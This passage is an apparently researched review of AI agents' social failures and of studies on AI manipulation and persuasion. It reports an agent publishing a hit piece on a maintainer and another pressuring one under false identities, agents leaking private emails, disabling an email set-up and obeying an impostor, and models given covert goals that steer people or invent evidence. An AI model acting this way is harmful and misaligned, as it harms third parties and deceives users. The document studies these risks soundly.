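It is less certain who decided on the attack. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published the operator's account and the agent's instructions in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The instructions described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions and not to back down when it was right. They also bluntly told it not to be unpleasant to people, under the heading "The Only Real Rule". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said his only response to complaints was to tell the agent to act more professionally.

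Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was posing as an agent. To support the view that the agent acted without direction, Shambaugh points out that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the post eight hours into that period. Software was therefore probably running the account, but the operator could still have sent it a short instruction. Nobody has verified the operator's identity or his copy of the instructions.

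If his account is true, the agent broke a rule of civility in its own instructions. But the same instructions encouraged it to fight back, so whoever wrote them is partly at fault.

### Lack of skill or a poor set-up?

One way to separate failures of social skill from other faults is to ask what a considerate person would have done with the same access, memory and instructions.

| Failure | What a considerate person would probably have done | A fix that needs no social skill |
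|---|---|---|
| Handing over an email with private details | Removed the details or asked the owner | Release emails only on the owner's request |
| Making ever larger amends | Stopped after a fair remedy | Reserve deletions for the owner and give the agent a way to end a conversation |
| Disabling the email set-up to protect a secret | Suggested changing the password | Provide a tool for deleting single emails |
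| Taking an impostor for the owner | Possibly made the same mistake | Check the account's permanent ID |
| Attacking the maintainer | Accepted the decision or objected politely | Have a human approve each post and remove the combative instructions |

The impostor case is the clearest example of a fault in the set-up. A researcher changed his display name to the owner's. The agent noticed this in the channel where he had already made suspicious requests, but in a new private channel it had no record of those requests and obeyed him. A tactful person with no memory of the first conversation might have been fooled too. Making amends without limit, by contrast, is mostly a failure of social judgement, because the agent had the information it needed to see that the demands were out of proportion.

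Better permissions would have prevented most of the damage in the table. Shapira and colleagues distinguish such problems, which ordinary engineering can fix, from more fundamental ones. One fundamental problem is that a language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's email as text in the same stream, so it can't reliably tell commands from information. They also argue that current agents lack a model of whom they serve, who else their actions affect and what they owe to each. Their agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, recently or forcefully. Greater social skill might help an agent recognise a suspicious request, but it would not let the agent verify who sent it.

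But permissions cannot entirely replace judgement. An owner may reasonably let an agent forward emails to her accountant, but the agent still has to notice when an email also contains a friend's medical news. A rule strict enough to prevent every such mistake would also stop the agent from doing much of its job.

The agents Doug and Mira both ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and received the same request, but only one complied, so it is hard to blame the model alone. The difference must have come from their earlier conversations, their configuration or chance. Testing the model by itself could not have predicted which agent would refuse.

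### Who bears the harm?

The people who set up an agent often don't bear the consequences of its mistakes. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent disclosed strangers' emails to a researcher they had never written to. After an agent attacked Shambaugh, he had to spend hours defending himself, while the agent's operator stayed anonymous and kept it running for six more days. Shambaugh contrasts this with how the news site Ars Technica responded after its article about the attack attributed quotations to him that an AI tool had invented. The site retracted the article and its reporter apologised, so readers knew who was responsible.

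Shambaugh was also unusually well prepared. He recognised at once that the author was an AI agent, so he didn't fear a violent stalker. He had already removed much of his personal information from the internet, and he had the time and knowledge to publish a reply the same day. Someone without these advantages might have lost a job offer before learning that the post existed.

People whose manner or culture differs from what an agent expects may be harmed more often. Lee and colleagues warn that conversational norms vary between cultures and among neurodivergent people, such as those with autism. Their labels reflect the views of three research assistants, and models trained on them may treat those views as general rules. For example, an autistic student who pauses for a long time and looks away may be listening closely, but a robot trained on such labels could decide that he is bored and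 change the subject. If this happened often enough, the robot would be useless to him. The role-play tests with partners whose culture favors indirect speech also suggest that agents have trouble when "We'll think about it" means no.

The same problem could be dangerous in a crisis. OpenAI's figure of 0.15 per cent covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It may leave out people who have learned to describe despair as tiredness or headaches, and a detector tuned to explicit statements could miss them too. A user who jokes darkly about death may keep getting helpline numbers when he wants to talk about his day. OpenAI's wider network includes physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries, which may help the company write better guidelines, but its published results are averages over all users and don't show differences between groups.

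An average failure rate can hide large differences between groups of users. Suppose an agent mishandles 30 per cent of conversations with a minority who make up a tenth of its users, and 5 per cent with everyone else. Its overall failure rate would be 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 30, or 7.5 per cent, and a minority user who read that it handles 92.5 per cent of conversations well would not know to expect a much higher failure rate. Testers would need to recruit enough people from such groups, let them judge the agent's replies themselves and publish the results for each group separately.

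## When does socially skilled influence become manipulation?

An agent that reads people well can do harm too, because it can work out what will persuade them. The landlord's agent, for example, could state the new rent and let the tenant consider it, or it could keep bringing up how hard it would be to move with her newborn. She might sign the same lease either way. Whether the second approach is manipulation depends on which theory of manipulation one accepts.

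### Four accounts and their counterexamples

Most philosophers place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion, which applies more force than anyone could reasonably be expected to resist. Robert Noggle surveys the main theories in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018; revised March 2026).

One theory is that manipulation is hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They see the deepest harm as the loss of autonomy, since people can hardly resist or consent to influence they don't know about. But guilt trips are manipulative and hard to miss. If an agent tells a grieving colleague that her team has already covered for her twice, she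 knows what it is trying to get her to do. Some defenders of the theory reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but a teenager who nags a parent for a phone doesn't hide that intention either.

Another account holds that manipulation, because it differs from rational persuasion, must bypass the target's reasoning. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest case if it worked as people imagine. Almost nothing a chatbot writes works like this, because a reader has to understand a guilt-laden message before she can feel guilty. Broadening the definition to every non-rational influence would include too much, such as graphic warnings about smoking or dressing up for an interview. Massimo Renzo suggests that manipulators use people's reasoning to undermine their response to the reasons they have. This fits the guilt trip better, but it leaves open which reasons matter. An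 agent that shames a user into giving to charity may make her respond better to her moral reasons but worse to her financial ones.

The trickery account holds that a manipulator leads someone into a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or too much attention to something unimportant. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account, because it covers many standard cases and avoids the counterexamples to the first two, but later rejects it. Emotional blackmail is hard for this account to explain. If a man truthfully warns his partner that he will sulk all week unless he gets his way, her belief that he will sulk is correct, and her wish to avoid it is sensible.

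The view that manipulation is a form of pressure explains why the blackmail counts as manipulation. It also fits a case from Faden, Beauchamp and King, in which a patient takes a drug he isn't convinced he needs because his doctor would be upset if he refused. But it doesn't cover Iago, who ruins Othello with false hints and without threatening him. Most philosophers who discuss pressure therefore claim only that some manipulation works through pressure.

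Joel Rudinow combined the two ideas in 1978, defining manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. His definition covers nearly all of these cases, including the agent that keeps bringing up the tenant's baby without saying anything false or hiding anything. It doesn't explain what deception and pressure have in common, but this hardly matters for testing agents, because a tester only needs to recognise manipulation.

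### A deadline, an omission and a reminder

Three cases show where the accounts differ. In the first, an agent selling a sofa falsely tells a buyer that the offer ends tonight. In the second, an agent recommending a phone contract says only true things but leaves out the cancellation fee. In the third, a user has asked her agent to help her save $200 a month, and it tells her that the jacket she is about to buy would make her miss that target.

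| Account | Invented deadline | One-sided advice | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes: the urgency is open, but the lie is hidden | Yes, if she thinks the agent is neutral | No |
| Bypassing reason | No: the buyer still reasons, from a false premise | No | No |
| Undermining reason | Yes | Yes, if the fee would matter to her | No |
| Trickery | Yes | Yes, if the agent leaves her with a false picture | No |
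| Pressure | Yes | No | Only if it turns into nagging |

The contract is the most difficult case. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) lists cherry-picking among the mechanisms that can contribute to harmful persuasion. But every advertisement is selective, and a customer who knows she is talking to the phone company's agent can check for what it left out. A user who asks her own assistant for advice has good reason to expect it to mention the fee. The same true sentences can therefore be ordinary salesmanship or manipulation, depending on whom the listener believes the agent acts for.

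The reminder openly gives the user a reason she chose herself, and she can ignore it. It would become manipulative if the agent repeated it every hour or told her that she always lets herself down. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits while also shaming the client about his body. They conclude that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to maintain in practice. A tester should therefore judge individual messages as well as whole conversations.

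### Can an agent manipulate without intending to?

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes incentives, intent, covertness and harm as four features that a definition of manipulation by AI might use, though each has exceptions.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward during training, though it may never learn to act on that incentive. For example, a video recommender trained to maximise viewing time might steer users into a long series, because people dislike abandoning something after spending hours on it. A language model can also learn to manipulate by imitating text from the internet, even if it is never rewarded for changing a reader's mind.

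Defining manipulation as covert influence is difficult because a guilt trip can be manipulative without being hidden. Covertness is also hard to measure, since asking people whether software influenced them may prompt them to say yes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) nevertheless treats it as a useful proxy because more hidden influence tends to be more manipulative. Defining manipulation by harm is difficult too. Changing the default on organ donor forms greatly increases registrations because people rarely bother to switch. Some philosophers would call this manipulation, but many would also call it beneficial.

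Intent is the most disputed feature of manipulation by software. Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This definition does not require consciousness or a human-like mind. They also discuss a stricter test by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, under which a system intends an action if it had alternatives and the action was at least as good as any of them, given its goals and picture of the world. This test is difficult to apply to a language model because nobody can directly observe its goals or picture of the world.

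A more practical way to test for intent is to change the situation and see whether the behaviour adapts. If a sales agent invents deadlines for hesitant buyers but stops when deadlines no longer help it sell, that is good evidence that it invents them to make the sale and not through random error. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* likewise uses intent to distinguish accidents from a systematic pattern. This distinction matters legally because the Act's ban concerns techniques used "purposefully".

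Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need not intend to manipulate; it is enough to pursue an aim and be reckless about how one achieves it. An agent told to "get a date this week whatever it takes" could easily meet this standard without planning to make the colleague feel guilty. Baron was writing about people, and software may not be capable of recklessness in her sense. As with the dispute over agency, though, a tester can record the guilt trip without settling the question.

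### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two ways influence can harm someone. An agent causes process harm when it influences a person by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts, which damages her ability to decide for herself. Outcome harm comes from what she then believes or does.

Process harm and outcome harm can each occur without the other. If the sofa buyer doesn't believe the deadline and walks away, the agent has still tried to subvert his judgement. If he buys the sofa and loves it, he has suffered process harm but perhaps no outcome harm. An agent might also use sound arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily, and she might then develop an eating disorder, which is a serious outcome harm even though the process was unobjectionable.

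A test that measured only outcomes would pass an agent whose lies happened to fail. It would also be hard to apply to advice whose effects depend on the person. Counting calories, for example, can help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. But a test that only counted manipulative techniques would score an agent whose threats nobody believes the same as one that changes thousands of decisions. It would also miss honest arguments that lead to bad outcomes.

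El-Sayed and colleagues focus on process harm, partly because people disagree less about it and partly because developers can act on it sooner. They regard manipulation as wrong in itself, though other considerations can outweigh that wrong. For example, a sick user's need for a doctor might outweigh it if an agent invented a deadline to get them to go. The EU AI Act puts more weight on outcomes, banning manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Researchers can't ethically cause such harm in an experiment, so they use milder substitutes, such as a poor choice between imaginary products.

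### How far hidden goals moved people's choices

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people got advice from one of three agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Of these, 116 made financial decisions, choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop. The other 117 decided how to handle low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work.

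Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. For the purchases, the harmful options were a product resembling an online scam, one over budget, and one with a low initial price but high subscription fees. For the emotional problems, the good option was to address the situation actively, and the harmful ones were withdrawal, venting and self-blame. Participants rated all four options from 1 to 10 before and after talking with the agent for at least ten turns.

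The neutral agent had instructions to give unbiased help. The manipulative agent had a hidden goal of steering the user towards one harmful option. Under its instructions, it would earn 100 points if the user chose that option, 50 if the user chose another harmful option and none if the user chose the good one. A third agent had the same goal and a list of 11 tactics, including flattery, false urgency and guilt trips. All three agents had information about the user's personality traits.

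| Decisions | Agent | Shifted towards a harmful option | Shifted towards the good option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% |
| Financial | Manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% |
| Financial | Manipulative, with tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% |
| Emotional | Neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Emotional | Manipulative | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Emotional | Manipulative, with tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The effect is large and holds in a statistical model that accounts for each person making three decisions. But Sabour and colleagues also counted a switch from one harmful option to another as a harmful shift, so 61.4 per cent is not the share who gave up a good choice.

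In the financial scenarios, the manipulative agent raised the average rating of its favoured option from 5.5 to 7.0 and lowered that of the good option from 6.4 to 5.8. In the emotional scenarios, it barely lowered the good option's average rating (6.9 to 6.7), whereas the neutral agent raised it from 7.2 to 8.3, so part of the harm from manipulation was that people missed out on good advice.

Most participants found the manipulative agents helpful. In the financial scenarios, 13 per cent of those with the plain manipulative agent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29 per cent of those whose agent had the list of tactics. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 8 and 10 per cent. Sabour and colleagues asked only for general impressions, so others may have been suspicious without saying so.

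Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to make an agent manipulative, since adding a list of tactics hardly changed people's decisions. This goes a little too far, because the agent without the list was also told to reason about the user's beliefs, emotions and personal vulnerabilities before choosing what to say. The result shows that GPT-4o didn't need the list, but it doesn't show that an ordinary commercial goal would have had the same effect. The products were also imaginary, and participants lost nothing by choosing badly, so they may have been less careful than with their own money.

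*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports that Shen and colleagues found similar effects when they measured short-term changes in users' beliefs after agents with hidden incentives gave them everyday advice.

### Counting techniques and measuring their effects

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured process and outcome separately. They tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments on public policy, investments and food supplements, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

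Participants first gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side, and the rest talked with Gemini for at least five exchanges. In both chat groups, Gemini had a covert goal of winning the person over to one side. Its instructions for one group were to use manipulative techniques. For the other group, they didn't mention such techniques and prohibited inventing information or deceiving anyone.

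Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and had the chance to act on it. They could sign a petition, donate part of a bonus, invest it, or give some of it up for a trial of a supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were invented, but participants believed their bonus was at stake.

Akbulut and colleagues measured the process by having a language model check Gemini's replies on public policy for eight techniques, such as appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one technique appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when Gemini had instructions to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when it didn't. If the replies containing a technique were spread evenly, more than a third of five-reply conversations without those instructions would include one. In UK tests in 2026, an agent used false identities to pressure a real software maintainer, although nobody had asked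 it to.

The 8.8 per cent figure needs some caution because it counts techniques, and an appeal to fear is not always manipulative. A warning that cutting flood defences would put homes at risk may be both frightening and fair. Gemini also had a covert goal in both groups, so the figure doesn't show how often it would use such techniques when simply helping a user.

Akbulut and colleagues measured outcomes with odds ratios, comparing each chat group with the people who had read the cards. Suppose 20 of 100 card readers change sides, which gives odds of 20/80, or 0.25. If 40 of 100 people who chatted change sides, their odds are 40/60, or about 0.67. The odds ratio is 0.67 divided by 0.25, or about 2.7. A ratio of 1 would mean that chatting made no difference compared with reading the cards.

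On public policy, both versions of Gemini changed more minds and won more petition signatures than the cards, and the two versions didn't differ significantly. On investments, the instructions to manipulate helped Gemini strengthen views people already leaned towards, but didn't significantly increase how many people changed sides or invested their bonus. On supplements, Gemini changed more minds than the cards only when it had those instructions. Without them, it was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences.

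More manipulation therefore did not reliably mean more influence. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's beliefs or behaviour, while maligning other groups and casting doubt on people's surroundings were associated with more belief change. Guilt may put people off, or Gemini may have used it mainly with people who were already resisting, which would make it look less effective than it is. An experiment that assigned techniques at random could distinguish these explanations.

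The outcome measure also counts every change of mind, whether it came from a sound argument or a trick, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call it "persuasive" efficacy. Separating honest persuasion from trickery would require an agent that openly argues for one side using only honest reasons, and neither experiment included one. Sabour's neutral agent took no side, and Gemini's side was hidden even when its instructions ruled out deception.

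The effects also varied by topic and country. Gemini was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements, possibly because the supplement cards were unusually persuasive or because safety training made it more cautious about health. Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A developer that tested its agent only on American investors would learn little about how it might influence patients in India.

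## How strongly can AI agents persuade people?

Most trials of AI persuasion, like those of Akbulut and colleagues, measure how strong an agent's influence is but not whether it is fair. In the largest trials, a conversation of about ten minutes moved people's political opinions by around 10 points on a 100-point scale, and recent models were more persuasive than champion debaters. Most of the effect disappears within months, though, and there is little evidence of political effects this large outside paid studies.

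### How a persuasion trial works

Suppose researchers want to know whether an agent can win support for a tax on flights. They ask a few thousand people to rate their agreement with the tax from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign each person to talk with either an agent that argues for the tax or one that discusses an unrelated subject, such as gardening. Afterwards everyone rates the tax again. If the average rises from 40 to 52 in the group that heard the argument and from 40 to 42 in the other group, called the control group, the effect is 52 − 42, or 10 points. The control group's 2-point rise shows how much opinions drift when people answer a question twice and chat with software in between.

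Random assignment matters because people who choose to discuss a tax with a chatbot probably differ from those who don't. It makes the two groups alike on average, so a large difference between them afterwards must come from the conversation. Some researchers also ask the same people again weeks or months later to see whether any change of mind lasted.

The number of people who change sides when average opinion shifts by five points depends on where they started and how far each one moved. Someone who moves from 30 to 35 still opposes the tax. If opinions were spread evenly over the scale and everybody moved up five points, about five people in a hundred would cross the midpoint. If most people stood near 10 or 90, hardly anyone would. The same average could come from one person in ten moving by 50 points while the rest stay put. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't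 panic, yet*, compares a 10-point shift to that of someone who enters a bar mildly opposed to beer, talks to the barman and leaves lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

### Models against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models against people who persuade competitively or professionally. The team ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Most of the team work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

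In the first three experiments, people rated one of ten UK policy proposals and then had a text conversation with either a model or a human persuader, without being told which it was. A typical conversation had six exchanges and took 14 minutes. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The experiments used six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, all instructed to persuade by providing information.

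One group of human persuaders consisted of 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They voted on which proposals to argue for and did about eight hours of paid research. They also had good reason to try hard, because they earned more per conversation the closer they came to the models' results, and the best of them won £1,000. A second group came from a four-round persuasion tournament among 1,154 ordinary online workers, and a third from a firm of professional canvassers.

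| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 16 hours of paid preparation, 25 practice conversations | 9.7 |
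| AI models | 6 | Instructions to provide information | About 13 |

The models' lead over every group is too large to be due to chance, and it held on all ten issues. No individual did better than the models' average. The most persuasive person, a coached debater, moved opinions by an estimated 9.9 points. Of the people who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking with a model, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with a person.

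The coaching gave the debaters eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the model, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and read what the model would have written in their place. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their one-point gain in persuasion could be due to chance.

Limiting the models' length and speed had a much larger effect. A model normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. Matching champion debaters is still remarkable, but the result means that the models' lead came from how much they could write rather than from reading people better.

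Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of checkable claims is the decisive factor. Unrestricted models made about 37 per conversation and the slowed ones about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how far opinions moved. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence about speed, because slowing a model down also changes the length of its messages and the waiting time. The participants' ratings do fit the explanation. Slowing the models lowered ratings most for the strength of their arguments and how much people felt they had learned, and only about half as much for whether people felt understood.

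The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up.

The rules of the experiment may have put the human persuaders at a disadvantage, because they couldn't paste text or type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker who could paste from a file of prepared answers might close part of the gap. All the persuaders were also strangers to the people they were persuading, so the experiment didn't test whether a model would be more persuasive than a friend or a family doctor.

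### Real money for a charity

People can change an opinion without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment tested whether they would donate money. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. They earned £140 an hour, and the best could win the same prizes as the debaters.

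Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the model an extra 21.3 pence. People who talked with the model were 6 percentage points more likely to give something, and those who gave also gave more. Participants rated the model higher than the canvassers on empathy, enjoyment and arguments.

This is the best evidence so far that the models' advantage extends beyond opinions, but it has two limitations. The model had instructions, based on earlier research, to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, while the canvassers relied on experience probably gained mostly by speaking to people. Giving away part of a pound that one has just received is also easier than making a large or regular donation, which would be a harder test.

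### Election experiments in three countries

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran persuasion trials before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the American trial, in which more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The model was told to be respectful, stick to facts and adapt its arguments to each person's stated preferences. According to Nature Asia, participants knew that the model would try to persuade them.

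Support for the favoured candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on average, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. The models had more success with their candidate's opponents than with existing supporters. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes with a model that favoured her. In *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, Bailey and Torres (2025) estimate that this shift was roughly four times the average effect of the political advertisements that researchers tested in 2016 and 2020.

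However, few Americans changed how they planned to vote. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the political scientist Lisa Argyle explains that the chatbot makes people feel warmer towards the candidate they oppose without changing how they see their own.

The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points. Scientific American gives the sample sizes as about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports that David Rand, a senior member of the team, told AFP that roughly one in ten people in those two countries switched when asked how they would vote that day. These were stated intentions, not votes, and some of those people might have wavered anyway. The largest shift was in Massachusetts, where 500 people discussed a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. One plausible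 reason is that few people had thought much about psychedelics, whereas almost every American already had a view of Trump.

Lin and colleagues also checked thousands of the models' statements. Most were accurate, but in all three countries, and with every model they compared, the models made more inaccurate claims when arguing for right-leaning candidates than for left-leaning ones. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models may have more information about one side's case than the other's. If so, telling the models to be truthful will not make campaigns for both sides equally accurate.

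### Raising and lowering belief in conspiracies

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, studied persuasion about conspiracy theories. The honest evidence on these is mostly on one side, whereas a campaign can usually find some true facts in its favour. In four experiments, 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true. The researchers randomly assigned a model to argue for or against the theory. Their fact-checking software classed about nine in ten of the theories as false.

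In most of the experiments, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. The experiments had no control group because earlier trials of this kind had found almost no change among people who discussed a different topic.

| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
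| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, GPT-4o raised people's belief in a theory about as well as it lowered it, and its standard safeguards made no clear difference. In the first experiment, however, large shifts were more common when it argued for the truth. Of the people who heard arguments against their theory, 16 per cent moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard arguments for it.

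Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its misleading effect by about two-thirds and left its ability to correct people nearly intact. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15 per cent of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory, often because the accurate facts it presented led it to argue against it. Belief fell by 14 points on average in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it was about two-thirds as effective as before. Only 6 per cent of its supporting claims were plainly false, down from 23 per cent, so it misled people mostly by choosing true facts and leaving out their context, like the agent that recommends a phone contract without mentioning the cancellation fee.

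An instruction of this kind does not protect people from someone who wants to deceive them, because that person writes the instructions. However, developers can build a similar restraint into the model. GPT-5.2 was also allowed to invent evidence, but it usually argued against the theory it was supposed to promote, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. The other three recent models mostly complied, and more than 80 per cent of the supporting claims from Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 were false.

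The false beliefs were easy to correct. After the first experiment, a second conversation in which GPT-4o rebutted each false claim lowered belief by 19 points, to below its original level. But this correction came within minutes, and GPT-4o had the whole earlier conversation to work from. People whom a chatbot misleads at home will rarely get a similar correction.

People were also more cautious about what they would post than about what they believed. In the fourth experiment, the arguments against a theory reduced the share of participants who would post in support of it by 24 percentage points, while the most effective misleading model raised it by only 9. The posts were hypothetical, but the result suggests that false beliefs from chatbots might spread more slowly than the changes in private belief imply.

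### What makes an agent persuasive

The fullest evidence on how strongly AI agents can persuade people comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In this study, more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed 707 political issues with 19 models, and the researchers varied the models' size, training, instructions and information about the user.

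Models were considerably more persuasive when they gave more evidence. Those told to supply facts moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as they could. Storytelling and other strategies from psychology worked less well than supplying facts, and two of them, appealing to the listener's moral values and encouraging people to talk about their own experiences, did worse than the simple instruction to persuade. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

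The claims also became less accurate as their number grew. When one version of GPT-4o was told to supply facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, because telling a large Llama model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, honesty made the model less persuasive. The likely explanation is that true facts are available on both sides of most policy questions, so lying adds little, whereas someone arguing that the moon landing was faked has few true facts to use.

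In the British trials, talking with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and talking with GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent more persuasive. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British trials were large enough to detect a difference of 3 points reliably, but they don't show why conversation was more persuasive. A conversation of seven exchanges contains far more material than a 200-word message, so the benefit may come as much from the additional facts as from the interaction.

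Training affected persuasiveness as much as model size did. A model built with ten times the computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive, while two versions of GPT-4o that were the same size but trained differently were 3.5 points apart. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change someone's mind most, and had the agent send that one. This added 2.3 points for open models, which anyone can download, but less than a point for leading commercial models. It made a small open model, with 8 billion parameters, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a developer's safeguards on its largest models won't stop a determined group that trains a small model of its own.

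Tailoring messages to the individual added surprisingly little to their persuasive effect. Giving models a person's opinion, the reasons for it and facts such as age and party added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. Argyle and colleagues likewise found no clear gain from customised messages. Neither result rules out that deeper knowledge of a person would help. An assistant that has read someone's messages for a year could infer whom she trusts and what she fears.

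The British team estimated an effect of 15.9 points when every setting was at its most persuasive, and 26.5 points among people who disagreed at first. Nearly 30 per cent of the claims in such conversations were inaccurate.

Most of the measured persuasive effect seems to come from supplying many facts quickly, which takes little theory of mind. An agent could therefore score poorly on tests of social understanding and still persuade many people.

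### Why the effects may be smaller outside studies

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. Participants in these trials were paid to discuss politics, while voters at home can end the conversation whenever they like. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching the voter, compared with $100 for a traditional campaign. This saving is useful but modest, which suggests that finding an audience remains a large part of the cost.

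In most trials, a person hears one side from one agent, but during an election they also hear competing messages from relatives, newspapers and the other party. Suspecting an agent of bias may also protect people from persuasion. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT argued for the consensus among economists and was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. Knowing only that a message comes from an AI seems to offer less protection, since labels on AI-written messages did not make them less persuasive in earlier research.

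The effects fade as well. In the British trials of 2025, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The longest follow-up was for the comparison with debaters and canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which could be zero. When participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

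As a rough estimate, if one voter in twenty had such a conversation before an election, average opinion would shift by about 0.6 points that day (12.9 / 20). After several months, the shift would be about 0.1 points (1.9 / 20). A campaign could hold its conversations in the last week, before the effect fades, but its opponent could do the same.

None of the election experiments observed how anyone voted, so the size of the effect outside studies is unknown. Sceptics can fairly point out that large effects should have left some trace by now, though such traces would be hard to find. Journalists and rival parties can see a television advertisement, but normally only the user and the company that runs the service can see a chatbot conversation. Users may not be able to report the influence, since most people advised by a manipulative agent in Sabour's experiment found it helpful. A shift of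 0.1 points might decide a very close race, but no opinion poll could detect it.

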